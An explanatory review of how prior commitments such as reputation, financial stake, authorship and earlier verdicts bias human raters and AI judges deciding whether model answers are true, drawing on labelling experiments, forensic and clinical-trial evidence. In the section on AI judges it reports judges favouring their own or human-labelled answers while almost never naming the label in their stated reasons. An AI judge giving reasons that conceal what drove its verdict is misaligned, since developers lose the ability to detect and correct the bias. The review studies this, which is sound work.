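# How prior commitments bias human and AI judgements of whether a model's answers are true

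## What is a prior commitment, and when does it make a judgement of truth biased?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to respond to questions and instructions in writing. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. The answers can be fluent but wrong, so human raters or other AI systems have to grade them. Developers use the grades to train their models, outside organisations use them to rank models, and companies and public bodies use them to decide whether a model is good enough for a given job.

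A prior commitment is any allegiance, stake, belief, authorship or earlier verdict that a grader has before reading an answer. Most graders have at least one. A grader may distrust the company that built the model, own shares in it, or have written the answer herself. If a commitment changes the grade, the grade partly reflects that commitment. This isn't always a mistake, since it is sensible to trust some sources more than others, and much of the difficulty is in telling when the influence is reasonable.

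### How graders mark an answer

In the simplest format, the grader reads one answer and gives it a single score. SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, uses this format. Three experts and five crowd workers rated its summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance on a scale of 1 to 5. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), 17 language models rated the same summaries on the same scale. Only consistency, which concerns agreement with the source article, comes close to measuring truth, because a false summary can still be fluent and relevant.

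In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes this format, which developers use to collect people's preferences, from single scores, which matter more when the number itself must be meaningful, as in marking against a rubric. In the third format, the grader marks an answer as true or false, or correct or incorrect. This is the only format in which the grader judges truth directly, and anyone with access to ground truth (an independent standard such as a checked answer or a test suite) can check the mark.

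Human grading is slow and expensive, so two kinds of AI system now do much of the grading. One is the reward model, which learns to predict grades. A developer usually collects many pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair marked, and adjusts the reward model until it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

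An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers when instructed to, usually without special training for the task. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more texts and a context, and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. The context can include instructions, criteria, worked examples and the earlier conversation, so information about the author can reach the judge in several ways. According to the survey of earlier work in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), researchers mostly validate AI judges by their agreement with human raters or with stronger models. If the human raters share the judge's bias, agreement will be high and this check will miss the bias.

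### Five commitments and the psychology behind them

Five kinds of commitment matter here. A grader can hold an *opinion of the model or its developer*, such as a conviction that one company's chatbots invent their references. She can have a *stake* in the result, such as a salary, an investment or a professional reputation that depends on the model's success. *Authorship* means that the grader, whether a person or an AI, produced the answer. An *earlier verdict* is a mark that she has already given to the same answer and must now repeat or withdraw. Finally, she can hold a *belief about the claim*, like a doctor who is sure that a drug works and is grading an answer that says it doesn't.

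These commitments often occur together. An employee of a developer has a stake, probably has an opinion, and may have helped to build the model she is grading. An experiment that changes only the name shown above an answer therefore tests the effect of opinion and gives little evidence about the effect of a financial stake. A belief about the claim differs from the other four because it concerns the answer's content, so hiding the author does not remove it.

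Psychologists described the likely mechanisms long before language models existed. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people strive for consistency among the things they think and do. Relevant thoughts that conflict produce discomfort, which he called dissonance, and the greater the dissonance, the greater the pressure to reduce it (a Newcastle University text, *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, summarises the theory). A rater who has approved an answer and then sees evidence against it can reduce the dissonance by changing her verdict or by finding fault with the evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes wanting an accurate conclusion from wanting a particular one, and argues that the second works by influencing which memories and rules people bring to mind. But people still need a justification that seems reasonable to them, and they often accept unwelcome conclusions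 when the arguments are strong. If that is right, a stake should distort grades most when answers are hard to check, and hardly at all when anyone can run the code and see it fail.

Confirmation bias is broader, since it does not require wanting a claim to be true. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) uses the term for unwitting selectivity in gathering and using evidence, and reports it even among people with nothing to gain. In one task, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tried only further runs of even numbers, which could never reveal a broader rule such as "any increasing numbers". A fact-checker who searches only for pages that agree with an answer makes the same error. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports the closest laboratory result for beliefs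 about a claim. Participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and rated them weaker, although they were judging the strength of arguments, which is not quite the same as judging whether a statement is true.

People's memories can also be biased towards a choice they have made. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had 142 students choose between two job candidates, each with four good and four bad features, and five minutes later tested their memory of which candidate had which feature. The students' attributions favoured the candidate they had picked, even for features that had belonged to neither. The students did not judge whether anything was true, but the result suggests that a grader who returns to an earlier verdict may remember better grounds for it than she had. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar,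 Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) explicitly compares such human biases with similar-looking patterns in AI judges, though similar behaviour does not establish a shared cause.

### When it is reasonable to consider the source

Suppose a reader trusts model A to be right 90% of the time on some kind of question, and model B 60% of the time. She notices something off in an answer, such as a reference with an impossible page number, which she thinks is three times as likely to appear in a false answer as in a true one. How confident should she be that the answer is true?

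The calculation is easiest in odds. Trust of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is true, and trust of 60% means 1.5 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies these starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is true divided by its probability if the answer is false. Here the ratio is one third.

- If A wrote the answer, 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.
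- If B wrote it, 1.5 to 1 becomes 0.5 to 1, which is 33%.

The text and the flaw are the same, but the reader judges the text probably true if A wrote it and probably false if B did. This isn't bias as long as the 90% and the 60% reflect how the two models have actually performed, because the reader who ends at 75% for A and 33% for B is using all her information. If she did not know the author and thought A and B equally likely to have written the text, she would start at 75% and end at 50%. Knowing the author therefore raises a perfectly rational reader's final estimate by 25 points for A and lowers it by about 17 points for B.

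A problem arises when someone else uses the reader's verdict to measure the models. Suppose A and B gave identical answers, with identical flaws, to a hundred questions. Her marks would average 75% for A and 33% for B, and a ranking based on them would put A far ahead purely because of the reputations she started with. Anyone who then combines her grade with what they already thought of A counts its reputation twice. If they treat 75% as new evidence worth 3 to 1 and multiply it by the original odds of 9 to 1, they get 27 to 1, or 96%. Their confidence in the answer has risen from 90%, even though the only thing the reader observed was a flaw in it.

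Whether a judgement of truth should take the source into account depends on what the judgement is for. A patient deciding whether to act on medical advice should consider where it came from. A rater whose grades will be used to compare models' reliability should grade only what the text shows, and readers of the ranking can then consider each model's reputation themselves. If the rater lets reputation affect the grade, the grade is biased, even if the same judgement would be reasonable as a belief.

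The belief itself can also go wrong in two ways. First, the reader may start with more trust than the record supports, as when she gives A 90% because she likes the company, although its record on such questions is 60%. Second, she may weigh the same evidence differently depending on who wrote the answer. If she treats the impossible page number as three times more likely in a false answer than in a true one when B writes it, but only 1.2 times more likely when A does, her trust in A's answer falls only from 90% to 88%, and she has excused the fault because it was A's. Nickerson's account of confirmation bias covers this second error, in which a person attends to how well the evidence fits the favoured hypothesis and neglects how well it fits the alternative.

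People with opposed views can read the same text and come away further apart without being biased, as Benoît and Dubra (2019) show in *Apparent Bias*. One of their cases is an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes. Both groups became surer of their original view. But the report described both a malfunction and a safeguard that worked, and which matters more is a separate question on which people can reasonably differ. Those who think safeguards are decisive would have started out more favourable to deterrence, having heard of similar incidents before, and would rightly find the new report reassuring. Those who look first at the malfunction would have started out sceptical and would rightly become more so.

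Benoît and Dubra call such evidence equivocal because the answer to the side question determines whether it supports the main claim or counts against it. Their model makes a testable prediction that the opinions of opposed groups will systematically move further apart when new evidence resembles what they based those opinions on, but not when the evidence is of an unfamiliar kind. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that the subjects in such experiments were biased, although they may have been. The same is true of two raters who disagree about a chatbot's answer. Kunda describes an earlier version of this dispute, in which critics in the 1970s argued that apparently self-serving conclusions might simply have seemed more plausible to people given what they already believed. Finding out whether people are biased requires either an experiment that changes only the commitment or a record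 of which answers were in fact true.

### Measuring the effect

The experimental approach measures the *label effect*, which is the mean score of a text shown with a given label minus the mean score of the same text shown without it. If a set of answers averages 7.1 out of 10 under a famous model's name and 6.6 with no name, the label effect is +0.5. Differences in the quality of the writing cannot explain the gap, because the text is the same. Khullar and colleagues similarly point out that a model may prefer its own answers for a benign reason, such as being the stronger model and writing better ones, but that no such reason can explain a changed verdict on an unchanged text.

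Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, use a wider version of this test for AI judges. They change something that shouldn't matter, for instance by adding an invented book citation to an answer, while keeping the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning. They count a changed verdict as bias, which is a little too strict. AI judges can give different verdicts on identical input, so a single changed verdict may be noise, and the average over repeated trials is safer. Also, a true and informative label can change a rational reader's judgement, as the example of models A and B showed, so a label effect shows that the name had influence but not that the influence was harmful.

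Determining whether a judgement of truth is biased requires ground truth, which gives two error rates. A *false acceptance* is a false answer marked true, and a *false rejection* is a true answer marked false. Both rates are needed, because a judge that marks every answer correct never makes a false rejection but accepts every false answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this extreme example and a more ordinary one, in which the judge accepts 30% of false answers and rejects 10% of true ones. With those rates, a model that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. The gap between the models shrinks from 40 points to 24 even though the judge applies the same error rates to both, so a distorted comparison is not necessarily due to bias.

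Signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, distinguishes two ways these errors can change. The grader may get worse at telling true answers from false ones, or she may tell them apart as well as before but require a different level of confidence before saying "true". Suppose she grades 100 true and 100 false answers. Without a label, she accepts 80 of the true answers and 20 of the false ones. Under a favoured name, she accepts 91 and 37. By the standard calculation, her ability to discriminate is practically unchanged and only her threshold has dropped. If she had instead accepted 65 true and 35 false answers, she would have lost much of her ability to discriminate. Her errors would have risen from 40 to 70, but the label's effect on her average mark would be zero, because she would still have accepted 100 answers in total.

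Unlike a loss of discrimination, a lower threshold can be an improvement. With equal numbers of true and false answers, the shift to 91 and 37 raises her total errors from 40 to 46. But if the favoured model is right 90% of the time, so that 180 of its 200 answers are true, the same shift cuts her errors from 40 to about 24. More false acceptances under a trusted name therefore don't show on their own that the trust was misplaced. That judgement also requires counting the other errors and knowing how often the model is right. If one kind of error is much more harmful, as when a false acceptance lets unsafe code run, it should carry more weight.

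When graders give scores, researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for one who guesses, and adding the same bonus to every score leaves it unchanged. For ratings from 1 to 5, the statistical model in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* similarly separates how severe each rater is from how good each summary is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials on three language models and found that changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, altered both their discrimination and their threshold. He studied the models' confidence in their own answers, and labels may not affect graders in the same way, but his result is a reason to measure both. Cacioli uses "sensitivity"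 for the ability to discriminate, while work on error rates uses the same word for the share of true answers that a grader accepts.

All of these measures assume that the grader was asked about truth, which is often not the case. In a pairwise comparison, one answer usually has to win, even if both are true or both are false. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models as judges on 29 tasks, with 50 comparisons and 50 rounds of single scores for each question. The judges often picked a winner even when their own average scores showed little sign of a difference in quality. A preference can also depend on length, tone or layout.

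A shift in raters' preference between two answers is evidence about judged truth only if the raters were choosing the answer they thought correct, or if they also marked each answer true or false. Suppose a famous name raises an answer's share of wins from 50% to 65%. Every rater may still believe that both answers are true and simply like one of them more. Belief can also change while preference stays the same. For example, a scandal about AI in general might lower people's belief in both answers equally.

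## Do people rate answers differently when told which model wrote them?

People think more highly of a chatbot when they believe it is an advanced model. It is less clear whether they are also more likely to believe its answers, because the closest experiment did not measure perceived correctness. There is more evidence on how broader labels such as "AI", "human" and "doctor" affect ratings of trust and accuracy, but the results conflict.

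### Describing a model as better or worse than it is

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed each of 162 people in the United States a web page that introduced a chatbot model by name, with its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants then used that model. Another third, the "oversold" group, used a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5 after a page about GPT-5. The remaining third, the "undersold" group, used a stronger one. The six models came from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the researchers swapped names only within a family.

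The participants used the model to reproduce a picture, write to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after these tasks, they rated how useful and easy to use it was, from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it was, from 1 to 7. Before use, ratings for usefulness and ease averaged 4.21 in the oversold group and 3.96 in the undersold group. Ratings for intelligence averaged 5.46 and 4.79. Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between the groups by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 0.43 for usefulness and ease and 0.66 for intelligence. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect.

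Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling the model. Participants who read an accurate description rated its intelligence 5.33 on average, compared with 5.46 in the oversold group and 4.79 in the undersold group. Overselling may have had less effect because people already expect a well-known chatbot to be good.

One sentence in the paper's account of the procedure puts the first ratings before the web page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. This is probably a wording mistake, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in perceived intelligence less than once in a thousand such experiments. The order still needs to be clarified, because the main finding depends on it.

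After the tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close, but they test only these changes and don't directly compare the two groups' final ratings. The same changes would have appeared if the gap had closed completely, so they don't show that any gap remained. The two groups also used different models. Nobody could oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so the oversold group had worse models on average and good reason to lower its ratings.

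The description made no detectable difference to the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5. Better models did produce better work, but the quality scores did not predict how participants' opinions changed. Participants' reports of whether the model had met their expectations did. Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's ratings depend more on how a model is described than on the quality of its work. However, the quality scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, which was as well as the human raters agreed with one another. A measure this noisy would predict opinions poorly even if people did respond to quality. The paper also extends its conclusion to public leaderboards, which is doubtful because voters on the best-known one compare answers without seeing the models' names.

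Even the gap before use isn't clearly a bias. The participants had not yet tried the model, so it was reasonable to believe the page, which was the best evidence they had. A test of bias in judgements of truth would check whether they marked the same factual answer as true under GPT-5's name and false under GPT-3.5's. Morabito and colleagues did not test this, and none of their three tasks had factual answers to mark.

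### Comparing real brands

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to judge the correctness of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The ten questions were about digital circuits, such as working out the sequence of states in a counter. The students knew which model had written each answer and chose which two to compare. For each question, they said which answer was correct, or chose "both" or "none".

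On the first seven questions, no model's answer matched the official solution, so "none" was the only right response. Yet the students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. Across all ten questions, they picked ChatGPT's answer as correct most often, although Gemini's answers matched the official solutions best.

This pattern could come from a strong brand or from confident, well-organised explanations, and Thota and colleagues mostly attribute it to the explanations. The totals are also hard to interpret because the students chose which models to compare, so a popular model appeared in more comparisons and had more chances to win. The main problem is that no group of students marked the same answers without seeing the models' names, so we can't tell how much the names contributed to the 68% false acceptance rate.

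A public test in August 2025 had the opposite limitation, because none of its participants saw the models' names. OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was colder. The company brought GPT-4o back as an option about a day later. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a website where visitors chose between unlabelled answers from the two models. Among visitors who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5, but a substantial minority still preferred GPT-4o.

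So at least some people preferred the older model even when they couldn't see its name. But the voters chose to take part and chose whether to publish their results. The developer also told both models to write short answers without formatting, to stop voters guessing which model wrote them, and this may have removed some of the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed. The votes also measured which answers people preferred rather than which they thought were true.

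None of these three studies randomly swapped company names on identical answers, for example by showing a Gemini answer to some raters as Gemini's and to others as ChatGPT's, and asking both groups whether it was true. The studies therefore give no estimate of how much a company's name affects whether people judge an answer to be true.

### Labels that name a kind of author

Researchers have also swapped labels that name only a kind of author, such as a doctor or an AI. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer health questions, along with answers from GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. A hundred laypeople then read ten answers each. The researchers told each person,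 at random, that all ten came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI.

The participants marked each answer as valid or not, and rated its trustworthiness and several other qualities from 1 to 5. The labels generally had little effect, and Shekar and colleagues report differences only in trustworthiness. Participants rated accurate AI answers as more trustworthy under the "doctor" label than under the "AI" label (*p* = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.3% of the time). The researchers found no such effect for inaccurate AI answers.

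The researchers infer that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other, but the data barely support this. With only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on inaccurate answers. Eight ratings for each of three kinds of answer also allow 24 comparisons, and about one of them should look significant by chance even if the labels had no effect.

In a separate experiment without labels, laypeople marked as valid 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. With acceptance already this high, a label could not have raised it by much for the inaccurate answers.

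Shekar and colleagues found a larger difference among physicians, though with a weaker design. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI answers as much less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six others, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign the physicians to the two groups, and the three who knew the source had graded the AI answers first, while sorting them into high and low accuracy. They knew during that sorting that an AI had written the answers. If the label lowered their ratings at all, the standard by which the laypeople looked too trusting may have been too harsh.

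Joy Buchanan and William Hickman had participants read paragraphs and judge, with money at stake, whether the author had made factual errors. Participants could also pay for a fact-check. Buchanan writes in *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day) that the "high trust" response had the highest expected payoff for a reader who thought a paragraph had no errors. Only some participants were told who had written the paragraph.

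The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do people trust humans more than Chat GPT?* reports that readers who weren't told who wrote a paragraph trusted it more if they believed a person had written it. When paragraphs were labelled with their author, readers were equally sceptical of people and ChatGPT, and they bought more fact-checks. Only the labelled group tests the effect of naming the author, because the other readers were guessing and may have guessed that a paragraph was human because it seemed reliable. The labels appear to have made readers more sceptical of every paragraph, probably by reminding them that ChatGPT might be involved.

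In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when people judged reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and the comments were identical for every label. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

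| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, with similar ratings under every label. The "human" label therefore shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Participants became worse at telling good arguments from bad rather than more generous overall, which should have raised ratings of the sound comments too. Those who saw either of the two mainly human labels were as confident in their judgements as the rest but finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that they read less critically.

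The author's reputation can't justify this, because whether an argument commits a fallacy depends only on its steps. A doctor's name, by contrast, is some evidence that medical advice is right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of bias than the others so far, although participants were not judging truth and a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. The error also occurred when the label was accurate. People with AI assistance wrote all the comments, and participants who saw that label rated the fallacies almost a full point higher than participants who saw no label.

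Until someone repeats the experiment, however, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Most people reading comments under a news story would assume that a person wrote them, so the group without a label should have behaved much like the group with the "human" label, but it behaved like the "AI" group.

### AI judges shown the same labels

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and AI judges and found that both trusted the same information more when it was labelled as coming from a human than from an AI. Eye-tracking indicated that people relied heavily on the label. In the language models, attention weights, which control how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, were denser on the label than on the content, especially when the label named a human. The models' decisions were also less certain under AI labels. Attention weights alone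 don't show how much a piece of text changes the verdict, so the difference in trust ratings is the more important result.

The largest effect on AI judges comes from *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), a test of literary taste based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the incident in 30 of those styles, and 556 people and 13 AI judges chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched each style. Some saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

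People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% when they were reversed, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. The AI judges chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a difference of 34.3 points. Reversing the labels moves the "human" label from one text to the other, so these differences combine a bonus for human authorship with a penalty for AI authorship. The results without labels help to separate the two. With no labels, the AI judges chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, so true labels lowered its share by about 20 points and reversed labels raised it by about 15.

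Queneau's fame can't explain the bias, because the AI judges showed a similar bias when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when Haverals and Martin described the AI as "award-winning". But the judges were choosing the better imitation of a style, so the result does not show that they would also think a factual answer false because an AI wrote it.

Two other experiments gave AI judges pairs of responses labelled by source. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured responses labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and put those of unknown origin last. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same order for human, language model and unknown sources when judges compared explanations and short stories. Its judges almost never mentioned the label in their reasons, so a developer reading them would have found almost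 no sign of the bias.

Unlike the human participants, the AI judges in the fallacy experiment judged the comments' logic almost independently of the supposed author. Nahar and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments, labels and rating scale as the humans. The labels had a small effect overall, but no two labels differed reliably after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

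Despite this stability, the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones less well than people who saw no label. Those people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher on average, compared with 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.7 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among people who saw the "human" label, the gap was only about 0.5. The comparison is rough because graders may use a five-point scale differently, but these figures suggest that removing the label would have helped more than replacing the people with an AI judge.

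### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. In the medical experiment, the labels changed trust but had no reported effect on whether laypeople thought an answer valid. A patient can think two pieces of advice equally likely to be right and still prefer to rely on the doctor's, because a doctor can examine her and be held responsible for mistakes. The author can matter even more in judgements of taste, since many readers value a story partly because a person made it. Labels may therefore have a large effect on trust or taste but a small one on whether people judge an answer to be true.

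Readers' ability to check the text may also matter, which could explain why the "human" label helped fallacious arguments while the "doctor" label helped only accurate medical answers. Participants in the fallacy experiment had read a short introduction to fallacies, and without a label they marked the bad arguments down heavily. A reassuring label could have made them stop looking for errors they would otherwise have found. Most of the laypeople in the medical experiment did not notice inaccurate advice even without a label, so a reassuring label had little scrutiny to reduce. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment varied how easy the errors were to find.

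A label's effect can also depend on what else the reader expects to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. When every item has the same label, the label gives no reason to trust one less than another. This would explain why labels mattered in Haverals and Martin's side-by-side comparisons but did little in the medical experiment, where one label covered all ten answers. It doesn't explain the fallacy experiment, where one label covered all 32 comments and still had a large effect.

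The grading format is a likely cause of this difference among AI judges. Haverals and Martin, like the two experiments with labelled pairs, made the judge choose a winner, whereas the judges of fallacies scored each comment separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that AI judges often pick a winner even when two answers are nearly tied, so a label that would move a score by only a tenth of a point can decide the result. But the experiments also used different models and material, and fallacies have a more definite right answer than stories do, so format may be only part of the explanation.

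The meaning of "AI" has also changed. The medical answers came from GPT-3, and Buchanan describes her paper as a product of 2023, when stories of invented references were shaping ChatGPT's reputation. Someone who sees the label "AI" on an answer today may think of a far more capable system, or of careless, mass-produced text. Morabito and colleagues' participants rated GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 differently although both are AI, so an average penalty for the label "AI" is a poor guide to how a rater will judge an answer labelled with the name of a model she admires.

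## Do graders with a stake in the developer mark its model more favourably?

The best experiments on financial and professional stakes, which come from courts and hospitals, suggest that graders with a stake probably do mark more favourably when grading requires judgement. In the AI cases below, developers chose or supplied the graders, but employees and outsiders did not mark the same answers, so we can't tell from these cases how large the effect is.

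### How a stake could change a result

An employee marking her company's new model on a mathematics test may find some proofs plainly right or wrong, while others skip a step that could be obvious or could be the hardest part. She may mark those incomplete proofs generously because a good score helps her company. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) describes how a similar bias could affect expert witnesses. Working for one side can make an expert feel part of a team, and the expert may unconsciously stress the evidence that suits that side.

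The employee can also favour the model through her choice of rubric. A proof that reaches the right conclusion with a gap in the argument might lose a single point under one rubric and receive no points under another. If she chooses the more lenient rubric, even an impartial grader who follows it will give the model a high score.

Rechecking only the unwelcome verdicts also raises the score. Suppose 70 of the model's 100 answers are correct, and the employee misjudges 10% of both the correct and the wrong answers. She accepts 63 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, for a score of 66. She then rereads only the 34 answers she rejected, with the same error rate. If her new mistakes are independent of her old ones, she accepts about 6 more correct answers and 3 more wrong ones, and the score rises to 75. If she had instead rechecked only the answers she accepted, the score would have fallen to 57.

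Finally, the company can choose which results to publish. If fair tests of a model average 70 with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the company runs five and publishes only the best, the published score will average about 73.5.

A developer's employee who reads an answer generously biases the verdict on that answer. Even if the employee reads every answer impartially, selective rechecking and publication can bias the overall result. Independent graders can detect generous readings by marking the same answers again, but to detect selection they also need a record of every test and every recheck.

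### Forensic experts told which side had hired them

In American courts, prosecution and defence can each hire an expert to assess how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe studies of real cases in which opposing experts assessed the same sexual offenders and tended to give scores that helped their own side. But lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. As *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, studies of real cases can't determine the cause of this pattern.

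In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same four case files. Each expert was led to believe that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence, assigned at random. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

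The largest reported difference had a Cohen's *d* of 0.85. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gave a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The typical difference was smaller.

Random assignment rules out lawyers having selected sympathetic experts. The experts were using well-researched scales, so the result also suggests that a good rubric does not fully protect against the bias a stake creates. A grader's assurance that her employer doesn't influence her is weak evidence, since follow-up surveys found that experts knew about the bias in general but often didn't see that they were vulnerable to it themselves.

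The size of the effect is harder to transfer to AI. The experiment compared two opposed sides, but a test of a developer's staff would compare them with neutral graders, so the gap might be half as large. On the other hand, an employee who owns shares in the company and has spent years on the model has more at stake than an expert paid for one review. The experts were also judging risk, which they couldn't check against a known answer the way a grader can check arithmetic.

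### Doctors who knew which patients had the treatment

Clinical trials show how much difference a few generous judgements can make. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, two sets of assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. One set knew which patients had received the experimental treatment, and the other, the blinded set, did not.

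For each set, the reviewers calculated the treatment's odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.70, unblinded assessors would find about 0.45 at this average.

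The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups of patients, but especially towards treated patients. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. Even so, in the median trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates of the treatment's effect.

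The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of models. Suppose an independent grader marks 100 answers from each of two models and finds 50 of the old model's correct and 60 of the new one's. An employee of the developer gives the same verdicts, except that she accepts six more of the new model's answers. The two graders agree on 97% of the answers, but the new model's lead grows from 10 percentage points to 16. High agreement between staff and outsiders therefore doesn't show that a stake had no important effect.

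A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covers 16 trials in which assessors scored outcomes such as the severity of wrinkles or angina. Unblinded assessors overestimated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, which exaggerated the average effect by 68%, although the confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%.

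The bias may depend on how much judgement the outcome requires. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports almost no average effect in analyses that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. Those analyses compare different trials, so other differences between the trials could hide a bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) rates comparisons within the same trial as more reliable, and their evidence of bias in yes-or-no outcomes as moderately certain.

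These reviews measure the effect of knowing who received the treatment, not of having a stake in it. In several of the trials, the unblinded assessor was the patient's own surgeon or doctor, who may have wanted the treatment to succeed or simply expected it to. The 2012 review scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of wanting the treatment to succeed, and found no significant association with the bias (*p* = 0.60). With only 21 trials, it could easily have missed an association. The results are therefore more useful for predicting how graders are affected by knowing which model they are marking than for predicting what a salary or shareholding adds.

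### Loyalty to a therapy

Psychotherapy researchers often test treatments they believe in or helped to develop, which the field calls researcher allegiance. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025), a meta-analysis of trials comparing humanistic therapy with other therapies, found that researchers' allegiance was often against humanistic therapy, and that many trials tested it in a form that did not count as a genuine treatment. It also cites an earlier analysis in which supportive therapy for depression, a related approach, worked as well as other therapies after adjustment for allegiance.

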